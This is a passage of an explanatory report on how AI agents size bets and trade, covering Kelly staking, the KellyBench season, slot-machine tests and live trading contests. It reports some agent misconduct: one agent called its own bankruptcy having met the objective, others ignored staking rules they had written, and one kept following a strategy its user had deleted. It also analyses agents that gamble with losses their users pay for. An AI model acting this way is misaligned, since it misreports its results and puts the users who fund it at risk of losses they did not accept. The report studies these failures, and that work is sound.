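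The pictures therefore mostly changed the models' willingness to take the risk rather than their estimates of the odds. A user who had an agent write down its estimate of the odds before investing would have noticed nothing wrong, although the estimates also shifted when Zheng asked for them immediately after the picture. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models. Describing memories also draws more attention to a picture than an agent would normally give one on a web page, so the experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary use.

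Training can have a similar effect. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on negative ones. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the other.

The way an investment is described can also affect a model's decision. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 48 models 25 questions, each in a neutral and a biased version. The models were more likely to recommend a bond described as having a 90% chance of keeping its credit rating than one described as having a 10% chance of losing it. Mentioning a share's price from a year earlier also affected how they valued the share, although they already had all the information they needed.

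Newer models resisted these cues better but showed a much stronger aversion to losses. This is compatible with their near-neutral choices in the token gambles, because nobody could lose anything in those. Tests of how an agent will invest should include choices in which the client can lose money.

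## How agents size repeated stakes and react to losses

An agent with a trading account makes many bets with the same money. Each loss leaves it less to stake on the next bet, and it has to stop if it loses everything. A bet that is good once can therefore be bad to repeat if the agent stakes too much of the budget each time.

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and can bet repeatedly at even odds, so a winning bet earns a profit equal to the stake. It wins 55% of the time, so each dollar staked earns 10 cents on average. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected value, with an average balance of about $2,594 after ten bets. But the agent has only about a 1 in 400 chance of ending with $1,024,000, and otherwise it ends with nothing.

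A strictly risk-neutral agent would make all ten bets. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several newer models were close to risk-neutral in single gambles. Risk neutrality does little harm to a cautious user in one small purchase, but an agent that repeatedly bet its whole budget this way would almost certainly lose everything.

### How much to stake

In 1956 the researcher John Kelly published a formula for the stake that makes a budget grow fastest in the long run:

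*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Here *f* is the share of the budget to stake, *p* is the chance of winning, and *r* is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. At even odds *r* is 1, so the stake for a bet with a 55% chance of winning is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10% of the budget. The agent recalculates after every bet, so it stakes $100 of its first $1,000, then $110 after a win or $90 after a loss. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the agent should not bet.

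The average growth per bet is

*p* × ln(1 + *rf*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

The formula uses logarithms because gains and losses multiply, so losing 10% and then gaining 10% turns $1,000 into $990. For a 10% stake, it gives 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or growth of about 0.5% per bet. The table compares other stakes when the true chance of winning is 55%. The typical balance is the balance after 110 wins and 90 losses, the most likely result of 200 bets.

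| Share staked | Growth per bet | Typical balance after 200 bets | Average balance after 200 bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.4% | $2,118 | $2,712 |
| 10% | 0.5% | $2,723 | $7,316 |
| 20% | about 0% | $973 | $52,500 |
| 40% | −4.5% | $0.13 | $2.6 million |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky runs dominate it, but almost every user whose agent staked 40% would lose nearly everything.

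An agent that overestimates its chances can end up in the lower rows without liking risk. If it believes it has a 60% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 20%, and growth falls to about zero. If it believes the chance is 70%, it stakes 40% and is soon close to ruin, even though every bet is in its favour.

Even odds imply a 50% chance of winning. The agent's estimate of 60% is about equally far from the true 55%, so it is no more accurate than the odds. At fair odds, an agent that follows the Kelly formula grows its budget only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds.

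Professional gamblers therefore often stake only a fraction of what the Kelly formula gives. An agent that wrongly believes it has a 60% chance of winning would stake 10% at half Kelly, which happens to be the correct amount. If its estimate was correct, half Kelly still gives about three quarters of the growth of full Kelly, with swings half as large. Errors also don't cancel out over many bets, because an agent bets where its estimate most exceeds the bookmaker's, and those bets disproportionately include the ones where its estimate is too high.

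*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bill Benter dealt with this problem when he bet on horse races in Hong Kong. He combined the probabilities from his computer model with those implied by the public's bets, and staked a fraction of the Kelly stake. He also limited his bets because large ones moved the odds against him.

The right stake depends on the user, even when the agent knows the odds exactly. The Kelly stake suits a user whose *g* is 1 in the earlier formula *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*g*), where *x* is the whole budget. On the same bets, a more cautious user with a *g* of 2 would want a stake of about 5%, and a bolder one with a *g* of 0.5 would want about 20%. The bolder user accepts a typical result of no growth in return for a chance of a very large win. The right stake also depends on what else the user owns. Someone who gives an agent 1% of their savings may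 sensibly want it to stake much more than 10% of that budget.

### A season of football bets

Grady and colleagues tested whether agents could find good bets and size them well over the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each agent started with the equivalent of £100,000 and bet one matchday at a time. It saw the day's odds and could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 total goals. After each matchday it received the results and new player statistics. It had match records going back to 1993 and tools to build prediction models, but no internet access.

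The agents' task was to maximise the long-run growth of their balance, and their score was the change in its logarithm, which is what the Kelly stake maximises. They had to bet at least a penny on each of the 120 matchdays. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a random bettor would lose about 5p of every pound staked. One who staked 5% of the balance each matchday would lose about a quarter of it, on average, over the season.

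Five models played the season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Prediction error compared with the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | +0.068 |
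| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | +0.080 |

The last column uses log loss, a score that penalizes confident wrong predictions. A positive figure means the agent's probabilities were worse than the bookmakers' on the bets it placed. Every model's probabilities were worse, and the models with larger errors lost more money. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

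Grady and colleagues conclude that poor prediction was the main cause of the losses and that poor staking often made them worse. The Kelly formula supports this conclusion, because it gives a stake of zero for an agent whose probabilities are worse than the bookmaker's. Such an agent has no advantage to exploit, so careful staking can only slow its losses.

The two errors combined in the opening match of one Opus 4.6 run. Burnley, a newly promoted club, were playing the champions, Manchester City. The odds on Burnley were 8.0, so a winning £1 bet would return £8 including the stake, which implies a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win. The agent's prediction model put the chance at 40.1%. With *r* = 7, the Kelly stake is (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7, or about 32% of the budget. The agent staked a quarter of that, about 8% of the budget, and lost it along with two smaller bets on the same match.

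By staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount, this agent avoided losing almost a third of its money in one afternoon. But if the bookmakers' odds were about right, it should not have bet at all. The agent later rebuilt its model to combine its own predictions with the bookmakers' odds, much as Benter had done, and finished the season close to break-even.

### Staking rules that agents wrote but did not follow

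Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its written reasoning. But in nine of the 25 runs, the agent placed its bets without using Kelly or any other principled rule, and in seven runs it wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it.

One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly stake, but the function never ran because the agent repeatedly failed to format its commands correctly. It ended its run by accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. A lottery test would not have predicted this, because the agent's attitude to risk, as far as its code showed, was conservative.

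Other agents made mistakes in sizing their bets. One Gemini agent placed thirteen bets on the second matchday that together came to 38% of its balance, and it never recovered. The Kelly formula covers one bet at a time, so an agent that places several at once has to make each one smaller, because they can all lose together. Another Gemini agent staked the same sum on every bet, about 4.5% of its starting balance. A fixed stake becomes a larger share of the balance as the balance shrinks, and this one would have been 18% of what was left once three quarters of the money had gone. This agent also went bankrupt, and it described its bankruptcy as having met the objective.

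Conservative stakes could limit the damage from an agent's bad calculation. The most profitable Opus 4.6 run relied on a test against past seasons that showed an impossible return of 9,858%, because the agent had accidentally let its model learn from the test matches. It staked only a quarter of the Kelly stake, with a limit of 8% of the balance per bet, and finished 21.5% up. The profit was partly luck, but the limit kept the faulty test from having much effect. GPT-5.4's best run was also lucky. The agent staked 8% at a time, lost ten bets in a row in the spring, and recovered by winning a single bet at odds of 10.

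### What an agent should learn from losing

A run of losses can mean that the agent was unlucky or that its estimates are wrong. In the example with even odds, an agent would need about 400 bets to tell from its results, with reasonable confidence, whether its true chance of winning was 55% or 50%. Most of the football agents placed fewer than that all season. An agent learns faster by comparing its predicted probabilities with the bookmakers', match by match, than by watching its balance.

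One GPT-5.4 agent spent about 160 tool calls building a model before placing any bet, found that the model's predictions were slightly worse than the odds, and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays. Betting so little is very nearly the right amount of risk for an agent with no advantage.

GLM-5's agents often found the cause of their losses but didn't fix it. One wrote three critiques of its own method, each correctly blaming an assumed fixed 25% chance of a draw and too much weight on home advantage, but never changed either. Another had more than doubled its money with some lucky bets on outsiders, but it kept betting on them over the last fifteen matchdays and ended with a loss of about 30%.

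On average, agents that kept updating their methods lost 11.1%, those that partly updated them lost 49.6%, and those that never updated them lost 70.0%. Updating may not explain the whole difference, since the stronger models also updated more.

Grady and colleagues also had people try the task, giving them a week to build a model. Someone with two years' experience of football models made 5.1% from 39 bets, and an AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. Even by the experienced modeller's own probabilities, those 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. The number of bets is more informative, because the modeller tried about 260 candidate statistics, kept fewer than ten, and mostly declined to bet, whereas the Gemini agents placed 360 bets on average.

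When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 their criteria for grading strategies, which included fractional Kelly staking, its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Giving it more than thirty research papers on betting did not help. A user who knows a good staking rule should therefore put it in the instructions rather than rely on the agent to find it in research papers.

The test covers a single season in a market where even experts struggle to find an advantage. All five models now have successors, which may predict better. Better predictions would make some bets worth taking, and the size of the stakes would then matter more than it did here, because an agent with an advantage can still lose its money by staking too much.

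### Letting a model choose its stake

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated slot machine to test how models stake when, unlike in football betting, they have nothing to predict. Each bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the stake. The Kelly formula gives (2 × 0.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −5%, so the right decision is not to bet.

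Six models played, each starting with $100 and free to stop at any time. Two were open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The others were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. All six are small or older models, so their bankruptcy rates are not a forecast for the models that now run spending agents.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction" in their title to describe a pattern of behaviour, and do not claim that the models feel craving. They looked for signs that clinicians look for in human gamblers, such as losing control of bet sizes, betting more after losses, and raising one's own target during play.

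When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, they bet at least half of their balance in about a fifth of rounds, and between 5% and 72% of games ended in bankruptcy. Llama 3.1 8B's bankruptcy rate rose from 0.4% to 72.3%.

They also bet a larger share of their balance after losing. That share rose by 58% on average after a single loss, compared with 28% after a win. These figures overstate the increases because the researchers counted every decrease as zero. Some of the rise after a loss is also automatic, because losing shrinks the balance. A model that bets $10 of its $100, loses, and bets $10 again has raised its share by 11%. In games with fixed stakes, the share rose by 10%.

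The prompts are another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues used all 32 combinations of five optional prompt elements, one of which hinted at hidden patterns in the machine. Three quarters of the combinations left out the chance of winning, the size of the prize, or both. A model needed both numbers to calculate that it should stop, though it could have detected without them that it was losing.

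The free rule also allows larger bets, which could explain the bankruptcies without any loss of control. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same maximum bet under both rules. The fixed rule required the model to stake the maximum every round, while the free rule let it stake any amount up to the maximum. These prompts included all five elements, so the models knew both the odds and the prize.

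The free rule still led to more bankruptcies at every maximum from $10 to $70, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. In a larger set of games, GPT-4o-mini bet only $15 to $20 a round when the maximum was $70, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds. At an average loss of 10%, that much betting costs roughly $26 to $40 of the original $100. A model tends to quit early when it has to bet $70. Smaller bets seem to keep it playing a losing game for longer, so a limit on the size of each bet would not have protected the user, though a limit on total losses might have.

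### The freedom to bet again after a loss

A model that sets its own stakes can choose its first bet, change the amount after each result, and bet over a wider range. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these freedoms by adding them one at a time in tests of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
| --- | --- |
| The stake is always $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
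| The model picks a stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks any stake up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

Almost all of the increase came from letting the model change its stake. It usually stopped at the first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change it.

The games with a required $70 stake are a poor comparison because one loss leaves $30, too little for another full bet. The model that picked its stake once could have chosen one small enough to bet again after a loss, and it still rarely went bankrupt. In a separate set of games, letting the models change their stakes raised the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82% for Llama, but only from 1% to 15% for Gemma.

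Some of that gap comes from games in which the model never bet. With fixed stakes, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 games and Gemma in 21, and about 11% and 5% of those games ended in bankruptcy. When only games with a bet are counted, the effect is still very large for Llama but uncertain for Gemma.

Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to loss chasing, since a model that can revise its stake has a new decision to make after a loss. The experiment supports only the conclusion that being able to revise the stake kept Llama playing. It doesn't establish that the model was trying to win its money back, because playing any losing game for longer makes bankruptcy more likely. Either way, somebody setting up an agent could use much the same remedy, such as a rule outside the model that halts betting after a set loss.

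Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that had one. When the models saw an example game in which a player raised the stakes, bankruptcies increased in only one of six comparisons, so the models were probably not just copying gamblers.

For Llama and Gemma, the researchers could also inspect each model's internal state as it made each decision. They subtracted the average state in low-bet rounds from the average in high-bet rounds, then added the difference to the model's internal state during play. This changed how much both models bet, though the effect was clearer in Gemma. A developer might one day use such a signal as a warning, but this requires access to the model's internal state, which most users of commercial agents don't have.

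### Targets that move

A profit target might restrain an agent, because the agent can stop once it reaches the target. Lee and colleagues tested this with a second game, in which a model could leave or invest in one of three gambles that all lost money on average. The most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss, so a model that preferred the most variable one was taking more risk for the same expected loss.

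With an ordinary prompt, or one that told the model to maximise its reward, about 19% of games ended in bankruptcy. When the prompt asked the model to set its own target, the figure was about 36%. The bankruptcy rate rose in all six models, by between 0.3 and 33 percentage points. The share of choices that went to the most variable gamble also rose, from 26–32% to 38–42%.

Models that set themselves a target raised it during play in almost half the games, so the target did not work as a stopping point.

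Even a fixed target can make risk attractive. Suppose an agent has $80 left and is aiming for $150. A safe choice will never get it there, and a small bet probably won't, so it needs a large gamble. The delegate who was behind in the contest for a bonus had the same reason to gamble. A user who tells an agent to "turn this $100 into $150" may create that reason without meaning to. If the user also tells it when to give up, such as "stop if the balance falls to $80", the agent at least has an instruction to follow when the plan fails.

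### When the money is about to run out

An agent near ruin can change how much risk it takes without making an error. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a perfectly rational agent behaves when it must stop as soon as its budget reaches zero. The agent has no built-in liking or dislike for risk and tries only to maximise its total expected reward over a fixed number of rounds.

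Running out of money has two opposite effects on this agent. It can't lose more than its remaining budget *b*, so it counts a loss of *R* dollars as a loss of *b* if *R* is larger. That makes large gambles look better than they are. But an agent that runs out loses everything it could have earned in later rounds, which makes gambles look worse.

The balance between these effects depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. An agent with little money gambles when few rounds remain, because it has few future rounds to protect, and plays safe when many remain. If no run of losses could exhaust its budget, neither effect matters, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected value.

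In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin is equally likely to pay $10 or cost $10. Silver is better on average and carries no risk, so a user who pays for all losses would never want the gold coin.

With three rounds to play, the agent does better for itself by tossing the gold coin first. If it loses, the game ends with a balance of zero. If it wins, it has $11 and tosses the gold coin again. It then finishes with silver if it has $21, or with gold if it is back at $1.

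| Plan for three rounds | Expected final balance as the agent counts it | Expected final balance if the user pays the debts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silver every time | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Gold first, then as above | $6.88 | $1.25 |

Half the time, the first toss leaves the agent with a $9 debt that it never takes into account. With ten rounds to play, the agent starts with silver, because a loss would now make it miss too many later rounds.

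The rule that the agent stops at zero alone gives it the same reason to gamble that a contract gave the delegate with limited liability. A user might introduce this rule as a safety measure.

The gap between what the user and the agent can lose exists only where the agent can lose more than its budget, as when a purchase creates later obligations such as a cancellation fee or a loan that backs a trade. If a user loads $100 onto a prepaid card and the agent can spend nothing else, each can lose at most $100. The gap also can't explain the slot-machine results. Those models could lose only what they had, and every bet lost money on average, so a rational agent would have stopped however much time remained.

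Rational agents can also become too cautious for their users. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant starts with a small number of points, which represent a person's patience. A vague answer always gains 1 point, while a moderately detailed one gains 7 on average but has a 10% chance of losing 20. With few points left and a long conversation ahead, the assistant gives the vague answer to avoid being cut off.

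A spending agent could be cautious for the same reason. Suppose a firm gives it $1,000 a month to test advertisements. The firm may hardly notice losing that amount and would add more if it ran out. If the agent treats an empty account as the end of the job, it will avoid trials that the firm would want.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested a few language models on the coin game. With ten rounds, all chose silver. With three, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when allowed to reason for as long as they needed, and silver when told to reason as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver. The test was informal and used only a few prompts, and the models were instructed to maximise expected returns, so those that chose gold were doing as instructed. Still, the results suggest that a more capable agent may be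 more likely to find and use a difference between its own losses and its user's.

Increasing the loss would not close that gap. If the gold coin lost $100 instead of $10, an agent with $1 would still count the loss as $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty has no effect once the loss exceeds the agent's budget, and that the designer has to reward the safer option instead. That works in the coin game because the silver coin can never lose $10. If every option can lead to the bad outcome, no reward can rule it out.

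A designer can also have the agent plan over a longer period, so that it has more to lose by running out of money. This helps when an agent plans only to the end of the week for an account its user will hold for years. But a longer period also encourages excessive caution like that of the advertising agent, which needs to be told that the firm will add money.

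## Delegating trades

The football and slot-machine agents played with pretend money. Some users have given agents real money to trade. The largest public record of what happened comes from the DX Research Group, which ran two trading systems in 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

The authors all belong to the group, which builds the software around the model in a trading agent, so they have a reason to conclude that this software matters most. Outsiders can check the first system's trades on a public blockchain, but get only summary data from the second. Still, the results don't flatter the group. Most accounts in both systems lost money, and the paper retracts three earlier findings.

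### Real ether in 3,505 vaults

The first system ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, and an agent traded the funds in each one. Every agent ran on the same Qwen model and could buy only twelve memecoins, tokens whose prices depend almost entirely on attention. Users set sliders from 1 to 5 for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also add written instructions, but they could not choose trades.

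The median vault ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet users together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. This could be because larger vaults did better, or because users withdrew ether that their agents had never traded.

Losing half the money does not show that the agents took more risk than their users wanted. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that moved its whole balance into a token and back fifteen times would have lost half of it to fees alone. Anyone who funds an agent that can buy only memecoins has also accepted a lot of risk.

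The agents responded to their users' settings. According to the group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), agents on the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase, while those on the highest spent about 95%. Agents on the most active setting made six times as many trades as those on the least active.

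The sliders gave users no control over other people's agents. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they ran the same model on the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Agents also sold in rushes. In the largest, 438 sales of one token came typically 9.5 seconds apart. Holdings also grew more alike over the three weeks, so splitting money between several of these agents would have spread the risk less than it seemed.

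### Leverage of 5 in calm and wild markets

From June to August 2026, agents in the group's second system traded perpetuals on the exchange Hyperliquid. A perpetual is a contract that follows an asset's price and lets a trader take a position larger than the money behind it. Leverage is the size of the position divided by that money. With $1,000 behind a $5,000 position, leverage is 5, and a price move of just under 20% against the trader uses up the $1,000. The exchange then forcibly closes the position, which traders call a liquidation.

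Most of these accounts held a simulated $10,000 and traded at live prices. Six users also traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000, but the analysis combines their trades with the simulated ones. The results therefore show how the agents chose risks but are of little use for estimating what users lost. Barton and colleagues count only 19 users, so the settings of several hundred agents probably reflect the habits of a few people. Those people may have taken more risk because most of the money was simulated.

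Trading conditions were also more favorable in the simulation than on the real exchange. The simulation charged nothing for holding a position, filled every order at the current price, and liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have. Even so, the agents had lost $217,000 by late July. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the exchange. The agents' typical position was also about four times as large as the human traders', relative to account size.

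The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had moved in the previous 24 hours.

| Market | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
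| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group of markets and 8.6% in the most volatile. At a leverage of 5, a move of that size gains or loses about 8% of the money behind the position in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile. So the agents took nearly six times as much risk with each dollar in the most volatile markets, and they put more dollars at risk there too. A trader who wanted steady risk would have reduced leverage in those markets.

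Volatility explains only part of the liquidations, since the rate stopped rising after the third group, and the agents' settings explain more. Only 205 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Of those liquidated positions, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy (betting that recent price moves will continue) and had the trading-frequency slider at 5. Agents with this combination held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings closed 411 positions, none of them through liquidation.

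A user could easily set the risk slider low but leave trading frequency at the maximum, thinking it only affects pace. The figures don't prove that a lower setting would have prevented the liquidations, because users who chose the top setting may have differed in other ways, such as writing more aggressive instructions.

### What determined the agents' risk

Leverage depended mostly on what users had set. Each step on the risk slider raised it by 0.425 on average, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. Market conditions and recent gains or losses mattered much less, so these agents had little of the tendency to bet more after losing that the slot-machine models showed.

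An agent that uses 5x leverage because its user asked for it has followed its instructions. But the user probably chose that number with some possible loss in mind, and that loss is far more likely in a volatile market. To follow the user's intention, the agent would have to ask how much the user was prepared to lose.

Agents also tended to trade the assets the software listed. Each agent saw a list of nine assets out of about a hundred: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded. These nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. To check that the list caused this, the researchers compared the third-biggest riser, which was on the list, with the fourth, which wasn't. The two were otherwise very similar, but agents opened 290 positions in the third and 160 in the fourth.

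Showing agents a list of the biggest movers probably leads them to choose volatile assets, and these agents did not lower their leverage to compensate. The developer who designed the list therefore affected how much risk users bore, although few users would think of the list as a risk setting.

### When sliders and written instructions conflict

A user can set the activity slider to its minimum but write a strategy that calls for constant trading. In the first system, agents mostly followed the slider. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 3.95% of turns when their users wrote insistent instructions, up from 1.51%, but agents on the highest setting traded in 16.8%. In the second system, agents often followed the written instructions instead and traded far more often than the slider allowed.

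The same user could therefore get a quiet agent from one system and a busy one from the other, even though both had the same five sliders. The developer decides which control takes precedence and should tell users, because Barton and colleagues found that users treat the sliders as commitments.

Written instructions can also have unintended effects. In tests before the first system opened, some agents treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept trading to get back to it. When the developers suggested minimum rates of inactivity for each activity setting, agents on the most active setting traded less than those in the middle. Moving a line about the 2.3% fee from the prompt's eighth paragraph to its first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

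Agents can also follow instructions that no longer apply. One agent in the second system opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later.

In the first system, users who gave specific instructions, by stating when to sell or changing particular settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. Of 87 owners who never used the chat and relied on the sliders and the strategy form, 41% made a profit. But users chose how to instruct their agents, and those who wrote precise instructions may have known more about trading.

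### Making agents state the risk

An agent can calculate its liquidation distance, which is how far the price can move before the exchange closes the position. The DX group required agents to state this distance before trading, hoping they would then take smaller positions. The agents complied in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose positions of the same size whether they complied or not.

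Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often than those without one (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents with aggressive plans were more likely to state the distance, in which case stating it did no harm.

The requirement probably failed because it came too late to affect the decision. The user's settings had largely fixed the leverage, and the distance can be calculated from the leverage. An agent told to use a leverage of 5 learns nothing from writing down that it can survive a move of just under 20%. The football agents that wrote a staking rule and then ignored it failed in a similar way.

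Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, gave models in simulations reports on the risks they had been taking. The reports helped some models and not others. Models that managed 51 stocks gave a separate reason for each company while building up large holdings in companies whose shares move together, and a check outside the model had to reduce those holdings.

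In the DX data, an automatic exit had a larger effect than the written statement. Closing each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the result by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, mainly by preventing liquidations. The agents would still have lost money because they could not reliably predict prices, and the Kelly stake for an agent without that ability is zero.

### Alpha Arena

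Alpha Arena is a public contest in which the company Nof1 gives language models real money to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 and the same prompt. They traded cryptocurrency perpetual futures for just over two weeks. The models differed in how much they staked, how long they held positions and how much risk they took.

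Four of the six models had lost money when the season ended on November 3, 2025, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025). Together, the models had lost about 30% of the money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, while Claude rarely did.

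The next round, called season 1.5, moved to US shares and ended on December 3. The news site Aigazine, a weaker source than the reports on the first season, gives balances for some of the models from shortly afterwards, when the accounts were still trading.

| Model | End of season 1 | Shortly after season 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $5,953 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $5,940 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | not given |
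| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | not given |
| Grok (4.20 in season 1.5) | $4,208 | $11,139 |
| GPT-5 (5.1 in season 1.5) | $4,126 | $8,912 |

The first season's top two models did worse in the second season than the two that had come last. The reversal was not pure luck, because Grok and GPT had newer versions by then and the market was different. But a user who had used the first season's ranking to pick an agent would have lost about 40% of their money.

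In Season 1.5, models also traded under four sets of instructions. CYSF's *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student science-fair project, describes them. One was a baseline, another stressed preserving capital, and a third required leverage of 10 or 20. The fourth gave the model its rank and the goal of finishing first. Aigazine reported that at one point in the contest, Grok 4.20 was up 34.59% under the instructions to finish first and between 0.48% and 3.66% under the others.

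Those figures come from only one account per set of instructions, so they can't show that telling an agent its rank improves returns. An agent told to finish first has the same reason to gamble as the human delegate chasing a bonus, and the gambles that paid off appear at the top of a leaderboard.

### Agent design and choice of model

A trading agent consists of a model and a design, which includes its prompts, its memory and any other models that check its decisions. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, a contest with simulated money and live prices that tested the model and the design separately. In August and September 2025, the contest ran four designs with five models each. Every agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each of two shares and two cryptocurrencies.

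The researchers conclude that an agent's design affected risk and returns more than its underlying model did. HedgeFundAgent, which combines the opinions of simulated famous investors, kept betting on falling prices while the news was mostly optimistic. It lost 29% on Tesla shares and made 40% on ether. The more cautious DeepFundAgent, which keeps a memory of past trades, had smaller gains and losses.

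Much of the evidence for this conclusion comes from HedgeFundAgent, whose results were identical to two decimal places with all five models. Either the design overrode the models, or the system recorded one set of results five times. For Tesla stock, the gap in returns between the best and worst designs using the same model averaged 58 percentage points. Without HedgeFundAgent, that average falls to 42 points, and the average gap between the best and worst models using the same design is 40.

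The model could also determine how much risk an agent took. DeepFundAgent had no gains or losses on bitcoin in two months with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but with Claude 3.5 Haiku its returns varied almost as much as bitcoin's own. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models managed simulated portfolios in the same setup for 50 days and took different amounts of risk. A user therefore needs test results for the exact combination of model and design, and new results when either changes.

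### Telling risk from skill and luck

A high return can come from skill, from luck, or from taking a lot of risk while prices were rising. Investors separate them by comparing an agent's returns with the market's:

agent's return − safe return = *α* + *β* × (market return − safe return) + luck

The safe return is what government bills pay. Beta (*β*) measures how strongly the agent's returns follow the market, and alpha (*α*) is the average return that remains after accounting for that exposure. Suppose bills pay 4% and the market returns 12%. An agent with a beta of 1.5 should earn 4% + 1.5 × 8% = 16% without any skill. If it earns 15%, it has beaten the market by 3 points, but its user would have done better by taking the same risk with an index fund bought partly with borrowed money.

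In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) applied this method to six models that traded 56 large US companies with simulated money. The test replayed a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The calculation included exposure to the market and to investment styles such as buying fast-growing companies or recent winners.

In the median run of 91, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. No run had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run per model isn't enough to rank most of them.

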